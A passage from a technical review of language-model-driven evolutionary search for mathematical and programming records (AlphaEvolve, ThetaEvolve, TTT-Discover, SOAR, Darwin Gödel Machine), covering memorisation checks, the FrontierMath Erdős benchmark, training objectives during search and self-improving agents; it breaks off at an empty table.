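AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for Google's processors, but Novikov and colleagues note that the usual chip design software also found this simplification, independently and at a later stage.

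On sums and differences of sets, people quickly overtook AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve raised the earlier value of 1.1446 to 1.1584, but in 2025 Gerbicz and then Zheng reached about 1.173. Beck and colleagues point out that constructions like these need not be stored in a computer's memory, because the score can be calculated from the structure of the set. An evaluator that requires a complete list of the numbers can't reward this approach. Beck and colleagues give the best published value as 1.21, from a system called Hyra by Lin and Li (2026). The gain from AlphaEvolve's value to Hyra's is almost four times as large as the gain AlphaEvolve made.

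AlphaEvolve scored 0.8962 on the second autocorrelation inequality, a problem that involves finding a function with certain overlap properties. Boyer and Li then reached 0.9016 by following the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. When Georgiev and colleagues later ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also began to use gradient methods and reached 0.961.

| Problem | Goal | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve in 2025 white paper | Later result |
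|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | low | 1.5099 | 1.5053 | 1.5032 (AlphaEvolve) |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | high | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.9626 (ImprovEvolve with human edits) |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | low | 0.380927 | 0.380923 | 0.380876 (TTT-Discover, which trains the model during the search) |
| Sums and differences of sets | high | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.21 (Hyra) |
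| Hexagon around 11 hexagons | low | 3.9434 | 3.9301 | 3.9245 (ImprovEvolve) |
| Hexagon around 12 hexagons | low | 4.0000 | 3.9419 | 3.9416 (ImprovEvolve) |
| Packing 26 circles | high | 2.6340 | 2.635863 | 2.635983 (Hill Sampling) |

Others quickly improved on AlphaEvolve's results, which suggests that these problems still had easy gains left when AlphaEvolve was applied to them. The results were still new at the time, and later researchers had the advantage of knowing that better solutions existed. The gains also may not all have been easy. After AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound in the first autocorrelation inequality to 1.5032, Damek Davis tried to beat it with a range of optimisation methods and couldn't.

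The record for packing 26 circles has almost stopped improving. Hill Sampling's packing beats the one from ThetaEvolve, another evolutionary system, by 0.0000000075, a difference in the ninth decimal place. This gain isn't a mathematical discovery, and the two packings are probably the same arrangement with slightly different rounding.

### Ruling out memorised answers

Memorisation is a serious worry mainly when the search only matches a known result, as AlphaEvolve did on three quarters of its first problems. Nagda and colleagues found that, for the Ramsey numbers R(3,3) and R(3,4), AlphaEvolve's programs did no searching and contained the known graph, which the language model had recalled. These graphs are easy to recall because they have only five and eight points.

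Reading the winning program is a useful first test of whether a solution is new. Of the seven programs that Bhan and colleagues describe for the exact Zarankiewicz numbers, two do little more than print a finished grid, so reading them doesn't show how the model got the grid. If a program starts from random arrangements and improves them, its result comes from the computation, although the method may still come from the training data.

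A model that has seen a solution in training may still be unable to use it. The search missed three of the seven known Zarankiewicz numbers. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper with a complicated construction of Nikodym sets, and it took several hundred rounds to write the code they asked for, which produces that construction.

A result on Kakeya sets, the sets with a line in every direction, is harder to classify. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that agrees with a published one everywhere except in a three-dimensional part of the space, and is similar even there. The researchers had not given it the paper. The evidence doesn't show whether the model had seen the paper in training or the search arrived at the same structure because it is a good one.

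In some cases, dates can show that a model didn't learn a solution from its training data, because the data end before anyone published the solution. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses this approach in a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős, which consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, all posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The training data of the models it had evaluated by late October ended in June 2026 at the latest, and the models had no internet access during the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that future comparisons can leave out any problem solved before a model's cut-off date.

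This method can mistake an old solution for a new one, because "open" only means that the people who keep the list know of no solution. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper that describes the benchmark, that it is often unclear how much of an announced solution was already in the literature. Choosing well-studied problems reduces this risk, because someone would probably have noticed an earlier solution. An obscure problem may have been solved in an old paper under another name.

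Researchers can also choose problems that have no published answer. Kravatskiy and colleagues used their edited program to pack 25 to 30 hexagons, for which nobody had reported a packing. The model had no published packing to memorise, but the researchers also had no record to compare their results with. The evidence is strongest when a search beats an old, contested record.

### Whether recombining known methods counts

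Even when the answer is new, the ideas behind it may not be. Sander lists several "genuine algorithmic innovations" by his model, starting with basin-hopping followed by exact optimisation. But he writes in his introduction to the problem that the best existing circle-packing programs already use basin-hopping. AlphaEvolve's matrix search likewise added random noise, a different optimiser and a penalty that pushes numbers towards whole or half values. Each of these is an ordinary tool, but no one had previously written a program that combined them in a way that found the 48 multiplications.

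Mathematicians routinely recombine existing ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to applying or combining known techniques. They write that combining them can be legitimate research, and that even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. It can take experts some time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one.

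Georgiev and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's discoveries as "already within reach of current mathematics". They think it is good at the laborious work of finding the right combination of standard ideas for a particular problem, but is probably the wrong tool when progress requires a deep new insight. They suggest that mathematicians could use it to classify problems, labelling those it fails to solve "AlphaEvolve-hard".

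This judgement deserves weight because it comes from people who worked with the system at length, including some with an interest in its success. But it doesn't make the results trivial, because mathematicians have built on some of them, which is a better sign of a useful idea than the margin by which a result beats a record. AlphaEvolve's first Nikodym sets in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The researchers simplified them by hand and found a better construction, which beat the previous best and led to a separate paper by Tao. Another AlphaEvolve construction inspired a second paper.

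The matrix method and the kissing arrangement support the claim that evolutionary search can find objects and programs that nobody had before, even if the search only recombined known ideas. They offer little support for the claim that it produces new mathematical concepts.

### Open problems solved without a population

Newer general-purpose models have solved open problems without evolutionary search. An early example came from another Epoch AI benchmark of unsolved research problems. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, AI solved a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and had since failed several times to prove.

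The Erdős benchmark is more systematic. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the 68 conjectures for their difficulty and interest. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample, at a cost of $218, and proved another for $247. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because turning an argument into Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem was 18 pages long in ordinary language and 1.2 million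 lines long in Lean.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, which brought the total to five:

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

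On most of the remaining problems, 172 attempts produced nothing. If each of those attempts had the same chance of success, that chance was very probably below 2 per cent. All attempts together cost over $220,000 in compute, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Evolutionary records that supposedly cost $30 should be read with similar caution, because that figure leaves out the failed searches. Tao makes this point about AI mathematics in general, saying that developers announce successes but rarely say how many problems they tried.

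Counts of solved problems can also be too high. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search pipeline on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements came from seven problems, and that the search had unambiguously resolved four of those problems.

Progress has been fast since the first Erdős runs. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Bloom had criticised earlier counts of Erdős problems solved by AI because many of the problems were obscure and needed only simple changes to known techniques. But he regards AI solutions to three famous problems as a watershed for AI in mathematical research. One of the three is the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model resolved.

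These results show that some kinds of open problem can be solved without a population. The benchmark's design includes no archive of scored candidates from which a system selects parents. Astra could do more than write single drafts, though. It could get plenty of feedback by testing its proofs and reading the error messages, and it could also keep notes and hand parts of the work to copies of itself. It isn't clear that these extra tools mattered, since Adamczewski and Bloom report that on another set of open conjectures, neither the helper agents and notes nor a library of papers improved on a basic agent with minimal tools.

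A population may still be useful for the problems where AlphaEvolve set its records. A proof checker accepts or rejects a complete proof but doesn't rank failed proofs by how close they came, so there is little basis for selecting among them by score. In circle packing, every attempt gets a graded score. AlphaEvolve also used Gemini 2.0 for its first records, while Astra is a much stronger model that may need less help from search.

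General models can find objects as well as proofs. Besides Astra's counterexample, Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, which he said he had found with Claude Fable 5. Nagda and colleagues' Ramsey paper leaves open whether prompting a model directly can also find structures such as their graphs. Running Astra on the same nine Ramsey numbers with and without a population, on the same budget, would test this directly.

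## Training the model on what the search finds

When the generator is frozen, the search's improvements are kept only in the population of candidates. To move some of them into the model's weights, the system searches for a while, saves the candidates and their scores, trains the generator to write high-scoring candidates more often, and then searches again with it.

Updating the model can help in two ways. The current search may find better programs than it would have found with a frozen model and the same compute. The update may also improve the model on problems it hasn't trained on. Most experiments measure only the first effect, and many leave the compute used for training out of the comparison.

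### What the training rewards

The usual objective in reinforcement learning is the expected reward, which is the average score R of a single draft:

J = E[R]

This suits a model that will answer many users, because every answer counts. A search needs only one excellent program, however bad the others are, so the best-of-k reward is closer to its goal:

J_k = E[max(R₁, …, R_k)]

An entropic objective offers a range of compromises:

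J_β = (1/β) · ln E[exp(βR)]

*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) explains that this approaches the expected reward as β goes to zero and the maximum reward as β goes to infinity.

The objectives can disagree about whether an update is an improvement. Suppose half of a generator's drafts fail and score 0, almost all the others are routine programs that score 0.9, and one draft in 1,000 is an excellent program that scores 1. Training makes the generator more reliable but also makes the excellent program rarer:

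| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts that score 0 | 50% | 5% |
| Share that score 0.9 | 49.9% | 94.99% |
| Share that score 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Expected reward | 0.450 | 0.855 |
| Entropic objective, β = 2 | 0.630 | 0.879 |
| Entropic objective, β = 100 | 0.931 | 0.911 |
| Best-of-1,000 reward | 0.963 | 0.910 |
| Chance of an excellent program in 1,000 drafts | 63% | 10% |

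The expected reward almost doubles, while the chance of finding the excellent program falls by more than a factor of six. Training can easily cause this. If each update uses 512 drafts, about 60 per cent of the updates contain no excellent program. Those updates make the routine programs more probable, and because probabilities must sum to one, the excellent program can lose probability along with the failures. Even when the excellent program does appear, it counts only slightly more than a routine one under expected reward, whereas the entropic objective with β = 100 gives it about 22,000 times the weight.

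### Whether training beats a longer search

*Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvoTune, which adds training to a search modelled on FunSearch. After several search rounds, EvoTune pairs better and worse programs that the language model generated from the same prompt. It then applies direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to make the better program in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Each update restarts from the original model and uses high-scoring programs from the whole search, which helps preserve variety.

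EvoTune also changes the penalty that keeps a trained model close to the original. The usual penalty is D(q ‖ p), the KL divergence introduced earlier, where p is the original model and q is the trained one. A program that q has almost no chance of writing adds almost nothing to this penalty. EvoTune instead uses D(p ‖ q), which grows without limit as q's chance of writing a program that p could write falls to zero. In a test on bin packing, training with either penalty beat searching with the frozen model, but EvoTune's penalty led to better programs and a larger number of distinct scores.

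The main experiment compared EvoTune with search using a frozen model on three tasks: packing bins, finding short routes between cities, and covering a grid with small blocks. It used three models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters and ten runs per setting. After 22,400 programs, EvoTune's best 50 were closer to the optimum on average than the frozen model's in all nine combinations of model and task. On bin packing, the average gap to the optimum was 4 to 14 per cent smaller, depending on the model.

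These figures compare the two methods at the same number of programs and leave out the compute used for training. The results still allow a rough comparison of total compute. EvoTune with 16,000 programs did better than the frozen search with 22,400 in eight of the nine combinations. In those eight, training was worthwhile if the updates took less compute than generating and scoring another 6,400 programs. Surina and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work.

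ThetaEvolve trains its generator on one mathematical problem while searching for a solution. In each round, it chooses 32 parents from a database of up to 10,000 programs and has the generator write 16 edits of each. Training makes high-scoring edits more probable. Copying the best program would be a safe way to get a good score, so the system penalises any edit that only reproduces a stored program.

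In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) compared the trained search with the same search using a frozen generator. They also ran the frozen search for longer, with three times as many rounds as the trained search for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about one and a half times as many for the 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average of the best scores from three runs.

| Model and problem | Goal | Trained | Frozen, same rounds | Frozen, more rounds |
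|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, packing 26 circles | high | 2.350 | 2.027 | 2.099 |
| 1.5B, third autocorrelation inequality | low | 1.641 | 1.683 | 1.677 |
| 1.5B, largest determinant | high | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0.492 |
| 8B, packing 26 circles | high | 2.63598 | 2.63542 | 2.63595 |
| 8B, third autocorrelation inequality | low | 1.521 | 1.550 | 1.549 |
| 8B, largest determinant | high | 0.570 | 0.550 | 0.552 |
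| 8B, second autocorrelation inequality | high | 0.9444 | 0.9411 | 0.9418 |

Training beat the frozen search in every comparison at equal rounds, and in all but one when the frozen search ran longer. With the 8-billion-parameter model on the third autocorrelation inequality, the extra rounds lowered the frozen search's score by less than 0.001, while training lowered it by almost 0.03. A frozen search that has nearly stopped improving would probably need far more rounds to catch up, if it ever did.

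The circle packing results are less impressive. Training improved the small model greatly, but even its best trained run scored 2.523, below the plain grid's 2.541. The larger model had already beaten AlphaEvolve's packing with its weights frozen, so training could add only a few hundred-thousandths.

How fair the comparison is depends on whether one measures arithmetic, time or money. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so a round with training would take about four times as much as a frozen one. By that measure, the longer frozen runs still used less compute than the trained ones. The difference in time and money is smaller because generation uses the hardware less efficiently. The number of programs is also uncertain for the small model's circle packing. At 512 programs per round, 200 rounds make 102,400, but another table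 in the paper lists 307,200 for the same trained result.

### Why training still needs the search

TTT-Discover combines an entropic objective with a search that favours promising parents. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used it to train the open model gpt-oss-120b on one problem at a time, for 50 rounds of 512 candidates each. They estimate that a run costs about $500. Candidates averaged 16,000 generated tokens, so a run produces about 410 million tokens, roughly ten times the largest budgets in Oved and colleagues' comparison of loops with independent drafts.

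The system rates each possible parent by the best result that has come from it so far, and adds a bonus for high-ranking parents that it has rarely tried. It also adjusts β separately for each parent. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a large β made training unstable early on, while a small β later gave too little weight to improvements, which had become small by then. They limit how far each choice of β can shift the distribution.

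One experiment separates the contributions of search and training. The task was to write a fast graphics-processor program for TriMul, an operation used in the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. Every version wrote the same number of candidates:

| Can build on earlier programs | Training objective | Runtime of best program (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| no | none (repeated sampling) | 5,352 |
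| no | expected reward | 5,329 |
| no | entropic, adaptive β | 5,274 |
| yes | none | 2,061 |
| yes | expected reward | 1,986 |
| yes | entropic, β = 2 | 1,484 |
| yes | entropic, adaptive β | 1,203 |

The best human-written program ran in 1,371 microseconds. Training the model without letting it build on earlier programs barely reduced the runtime, whatever the objective. Letting a frozen model build on earlier programs cut the runtime by 61 per cent, and the full method, which also trains the model, cut the remaining runtime by 42 per cent. Replacing the entropic objective with the expected reward removed nearly all of the improvement from training.

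Wang and colleagues found the same dependence on search in ThetaEvolve. Training that always started from the initial program did much worse than the full system, and worse even than search with a frozen model. They explain that when the search keeps its progress, the model trains on a series of problems, each slightly harder than the last, instead of on one problem that it almost never solves.

The TriMul experiment is the strongest evidence that training can extend practical reach, but it consists of one run per version on one task, and the versions had the same number of candidates but not the same total compute. On the other tasks, Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with repeated sampling and, on some, with OpenEvolve. Those comparisons can't separate the effect of training from that of parent selection.

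Repeated sampling did surprisingly well on Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, where lower scores are better. The best of 25,600 drafts from the frozen model scored 0.380906, which beats AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. AlphaEvolve's record was therefore within practical reach of a newer open model without further training. OpenEvolve did worse with the same number of candidates, at 0.380965, although its long prompts caused many responses to be cut off at the length limit. TTT-Discover, which does train the model, reached 0.380876, better than any of the frozen model's drafts.

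Training the model that writes the programs takes more compute as the model grows. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) therefore proposes training only a small model that suggests broad changes, and leaving the programming to a larger generator whose weights stay fixed. *HarnessTTT* (2026) similarly trains a model that redesigns the tools and workflow around the solver instead of training the solver.

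Bhan and colleagues didn't train a model in their paper on Zarankiewicz numbers, despite the word "reinforced" in its title, so their new bounds are not evidence for or against training.

### Whether the gain carries over to other problems

A generator trained on one problem may have learned a general skill, such as how to improve an optimiser, or only the details of that problem. Surina and colleagues' tests of EvoTune don't distinguish the two, because they ran the evolved programs on new sets of items and cities, where the programs kept their advantage, but didn't give the trained models a new task. Yuksekgonul and colleagues explicitly aim to solve only the problem at hand. Their TriMul program also ran fast on types of processor not used in training, which shows that the program generalised but not whether the model did.

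Wang and colleagues tested the trained model by freezing their 1.5-billion-parameter generator after 150 rounds of training on circle packing and using it in new searches. On circle packing, it improved programs faster than the original model and reached a better final score. On other mathematical problems, which it had not trained on, its average results were clearly better than the original's and often as good as those of models trained on those problems. Its best results on these problems were only slightly better than the original's.

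This may be partly because the model learned to write fewer broken programs. To test a simpler version of that explanation, Wang and colleagues trained another copy, rewarding it for any correctly formatted edit that changed the program. That copy did no better than the frozen model. But it was also rewarded for edits that made the program crash or produce invalid solutions, so the test doesn't rule out that the successful model had mainly learned to write code that runs. The transfer test also used only one trained model, from the best circle-packing run.

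*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) tested transfer on many more problems. Its system, SOAR, solves puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids with their transformed versions, and the generator must write a program that applies the same transformation to a new grid. For every puzzle, SOAR draws 3,000 independent programs and then makes 3,000 attempts to repair the promising ones. It chooses the answer by a vote that gives more weight to programs that fit more of the examples.

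SOAR gets training data even from puzzles it can't solve. Suppose a puzzle requires rotating a grid, and the generator writes a program that mirrors it. The program is wrong for that puzzle but correct for another, in which each output is the mirror image of its input. SOAR creates that puzzle and adds it to the training data. This partly solves the problem that training has no success to reinforce when every draft for a puzzle is wrong. With a 14-billion-parameter model, training on a mixture of the best and worst programs, relabelled in this way, raised the share of training puzzles solved with 3,000 drafts from 29.3 to 36.5 per cent. Training only on the correct programs raised it to 34.7 per cent.

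Pourcel and colleagues trained on 400 puzzles and tested on another 400. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved with 6,000 attempts each:

| Model | Frozen | Trained on its own programs | Trained on programs from all five models | After further training on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.3 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 19.9 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.3 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
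| Qwen 72B | 25.6 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.9 |
| Mistral 123B | 26.3 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.5 |

The further training used the examples that come with the test puzzles but not the hidden answers. The columns before the further training show results on puzzles the models hadn't trained on, and every model improved. This improvement is better evidence of a lasting change in the model than a record result on one problem, although the new puzzles are the same kind as the old ones.

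For four of the five models, adding the other models' programs brought more than twice the gain from training on the model's own. Learning from larger models may explain the smaller models' gains, but it can't explain the largest model's rise from 28.5 to 40.1 per cent. The pooled data also came from more rounds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of mixing programs from different models.

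The frozen 7-billion-parameter model's score levelled off after about 5,200 attempts, so more attempts would probably not have let it match the trained version. Pourcel and colleagues report that the trained version still scored higher when both used the same total compute.

### Updates that lower the best result

The strongest evidence against training during a search comes from Beck and colleagues, whose Hill Sampling keeps the generator frozen and repeatedly edits the best program. They compared it with evolution strategies, a training method that needs only scores. In each round, the method makes 64 slightly altered copies of the model by adding random noise to its weights. The copies come in 32 pairs with opposite noise. Each copy writes one or more programs, and the method then shifts the weights towards the noise that led to higher scores:

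θ ← θ + (α / 32σ) · Σ R̃ᵢ εᵢ

Here θ stands for the weights, εᵢ for the noise in pair i, and σ for the size of that noise. R̃ᵢ measures how much better one copy in the pair did than the other, and the learning rate α sets how far the weights shift.

On circle packing, a learning rate above zero raised the method's average score, but its best single result came with a learning rate of zero. At that setting, the copies of the model with noise added to their weights still write different programs, but the model doesn't learn from them. Ordinary repeated sampling, which adds no noise to the weights, did better than either version, and Hill Sampling did best.

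This is the pattern in the numerical example, but changing the objective didn't solve the problem. Beck and colleagues also tried scoring each copy by the best of its eight programs, and tried a weighting that favours the best copies, similar to TTT-Discover's. Neither version matched Hill Sampling. Some versions produced increasingly uniform text, so the researchers raised the sampling temperature to restore variety, but this didn't significantly improve the best scores. Adding updates to Hill Sampling on the minimum-overlap problem didn't improve the results either.

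But evolution strategies are a crude way to train a model of this size. Each update tries 32 random directions in a space of 20 billion or more weights. The methods in EvoTune, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover instead calculate how changing each trained weight would affect the probability of the good programs. Beck and colleagues' experiment is therefore evidence against one training method and doesn't contradict the gains from the others.

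Their results with a frozen generator are a stronger challenge. On the minimum-overlap problem, where lower scores are better, Hill Sampling reached 0.380882 with the frozen model gpt-oss-20b, while TTT-Discover reached 0.380876 with a model six times as large. The best human result was 0.380927, so Hill Sampling achieved almost nine tenths of TTT-Discover's improvement.

The more successful systems also show signs of the conflict between average and best results. Surina and colleagues report that almost every training run raised the average score, but that significant gains in the best programs took more careful tuning. In the TriMul experiment, training for the expected reward improved the best program by only 4 per cent over search with a frozen model.

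### What pass@k can settle

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues compared models by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models overtook them when k was large. The researchers concluded that training had mostly increased the frequency of solutions the original models could already produce.

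A hypothetical example shows how the curves can cross. The original model solves an easy problem in 10 per cent of its drafts and a hard one in 1 per cent. Training raises the success rate on the easy problem to 90 per cent and lowers it on the hard one to 0.01 per cent. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate is 5.5 per cent before training and 45 per cent after it. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves the easy one and has about a 10 per cent chance of solving the hard one.

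Other researchers have reported that training let a model solve problems the original model had not solved. Nvidia's ProRL project trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual. Its developers found tasks that the trained model solved and the original did not, even with the most attempts they allowed. ThetaEvolve's smaller generator is a later version of this model, so its gains followed extensive earlier training. The 2026 paper *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Both sides may be right about different problems, since training can add some solutions and remove others, as it did in Wu and colleagues' study.

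Pass@k can show which model has the greater practical reach at the k tested, given the same starting prompt, but not that a solution was outside the original model's support. With more attempts, the original model might have produced a solution that the researchers counted as new.

Successes can also mislead. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 64 per cent chance of hitting it at least once in 1,024 attempts. The original model may then appear to have a skill it lacks. Program search is less prone to this problem because a lucky guess rarely produces a good packing or a fast program. However, a weak evaluator can still allow other kinds of false success.

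The bigger limitation of pass@k for evolutionary search is that it measures independent drafts, while the search loop depends mostly on edits. In one of Pourcel and colleagues' tests, the original 14-billion-parameter model wrote the first 3,000 programs for each training puzzle, and a copy trained only to repair programs then revised them. This solved 42.9 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 34.8 per cent when the original model did both. Pass@k for the first drafts would not have shown this gain, because the original model wrote them in both cases.

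To find out whether training helps a search, researchers have to compare the original and trained models in the same search loop. Wang and colleagues did this with their circle-packing model. The comparison directly shows whether training improves what the loop can find in practice, but only for the problems and budgets tested.

### Why self-training levels off

In SOAR, improvement slowed after a few rounds, even though a better model might be expected to find better programs and so provide better training data for the next round. The generator's programs became more alike on the puzzles it had solved. On unsolved puzzles, variety fell after the first round and then held steady, but Pourcel and colleagues suspect that too little remained to sustain progress.

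*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of a simpler case, in which a model judges its own answers. The model acts as a "solver" when it writes a single answer, and as a "verifier" when it writes several and chooses one it judges to be among the best. Training teaches the solver to write the answers that the verifier chooses, so progress depends on the gap in quality between the solver's answers and the verifier's choices.

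They measure ability by uncertainty, where lower is better. With U_s for the solver's uncertainty, U_v for the verifier's and G = U_s − U_v for the gap, they assume that

dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE, where E ≈ kG − b

Here t is training time, E is the force that drives the improvement, and k and b are constants fitted to the data. Because α is larger than β, the solver improves faster than the verifier and begins to catch up. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap shrinks exponentially to a limit of b/k:

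G(t) ≈ b/k + (G₀ − b/k) · exp(−k(α − β)t)

Suppose the solver's uncertainty starts at 1.0 and the verifier's at 0.6, the solver's falls twice as fast, and b is zero. If the gap between them halves every three rounds, the solver's uncertainty falls to 0.6 after three rounds, 0.4 after six and 0.3 after nine. Both uncertainties approach 0.2, and the solver stops improving as the gap closes. If the verifier didn't improve, the solver's uncertainty would level off at 0.6.

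In Sun and colleagues' experiments, uncertainty followed such curves quite closely. But the equations describe the pattern without deriving it from how neural networks learn, and a model can become more certain of a wrong answer. The researchers also found that adding a limited amount of outside data improved the final result, and that the timing of the addition during training made little difference.

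The evaluators in program search already come from outside the model. The gap can be treated as the distance between the generator's typical draft and the best program in the population, though this goes beyond what Sun and colleagues modelled. Training narrows the gap, and each better program the search finds widens it again. An exact evaluator can recognise a better packing however good the generator has become, so the model's own judgement doesn't limit progress. But the search still has to find that packing. If neither new drafts nor edits produce one, further training can only make the generator better at writing programs the population already contains.

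## Using the search to improve AI systems themselves

A search can also help a model's successors without supplying training data. It can find faster code for training and running models, or better code around a model, such as a programming agent's tools and instructions. Both relate only indirectly to the last of the four meanings of exceeding a distribution, change in the model. Faster training code improves the next model only if the developer uses the saved time for more training, and improving an agent this way doesn't change the model's weights.

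### AlphaEvolve at Google

Google is the only source for AlphaEvolve's effects on its own systems. Its announcements describe successes without giving the number of failed searches or the cost of the successful ones. In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported these gains:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication in Gemini's training | this step 23% faster, training time 1% shorter |
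| FlashAttention, a standard program for the step in which a model relates the words of a text to one another | up to 32.5% faster |
| Assignment of jobs to machines in data centres | 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute recovered on average |
| Arithmetic circuit in Google's AI processors, called TPUs | unnecessary bits removed |

In the first row, a large gain in one component becomes a small gain overall. AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small program that performs one basic operation on the processor, by finding a better way to divide a large multiplication into smaller ones. If "23 per cent faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel's running time fell by 18.7 per cent. For that to save 1 per cent of training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3 per cent of it beforehand, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only 5.3 per cent. A second speed-up of the same size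 would save about 0.8 per cent, because the kernel would already take up less of the training time.

If each training run takes 1 per cent less time, the same hardware can do 1 per cent more training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third of its previous level each year. At that pace, a 1 per cent saving equals a little over three days of ordinary progress. The saving does not show whether a model with 1 per cent more training finds the next saving more easily.

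Google also claims that kernel optimisation now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. This may matter more for later progress, because engineers who save that time can try more ideas and so could improve AI systems faster.

A job needs both processors and memory, and a machine that runs out of one can't use what is left of the other. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule leaves less of each unused, which is like adding seven machines to every thousand. The rule had run for over a year by May 2025, but the 0.7 per cent gain came only once.

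In an update a year later, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. They reported that it took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also changed Google's database Spanner so that it writes 20 per cent less data to storage for the same user requests. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger used it to make its chemistry models train and run about four times as fast. These gains are probably so large because experts had optimised the companies' code less thoroughly than Gemini's. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

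Neither announcement compares AlphaEvolve with independent drafts on these tasks, so the gains show that the search is useful but not that it found something the model could not, in practice, produce on its own. Chip design software later found the same circuit simplification, which is a reason for caution.

Researchers outside Google have found similar efficiency gains with open systems. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) collects case studies from computer systems research. The one closest to AI development concerns models made up of many sub-networks, called experts. The experts sit on different processors, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. If four processors receive 40, 20, 20 and 20 units of work, the batch takes 40 units of time, while an even split would take 25. A balancing program therefore copies or moves the busy experts, and it has to run again whenever demand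 shifts. OpenEvolve, one of the open systems, produced a balancing program that ran about five times as fast as the best earlier one. This speedup applies only to working out where to place the experts, so the model itself speeds up by much less.

Such savings don't always need a loop: on PRISM, the scheduling task for language-model servers, independent drafts from gpt-5-mini did about as well.

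### Agents that rewrite their own code

A language model needs a scaffold to repair a bug in a large program. The scaffold is the code and prompts that let the model open files, run tests and try again. Because the scaffold is a program, a search can evolve it without changing the model's weights. This changes the prompts the model receives and how the system uses its answers, which can extend what the model can do in practice.

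Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites itself whenever it can prove that doing so would help. Nobody can prove this for a real programming agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent read the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its own code. The child entered the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

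In AlphaEvolve, the program being improved is separate from the system that changes it. Here, each agent writes its own successor, so a better file editor can help it both solve benchmark tasks and write the next agent. The procedures for choosing parents and maintaining the archive remain fixed.

The benchmarks were SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real Python projects, and Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages. Zhang and colleagues then ran the starting agent and the best evolved agent with other models:

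| Benchmark | Model inside the agent | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
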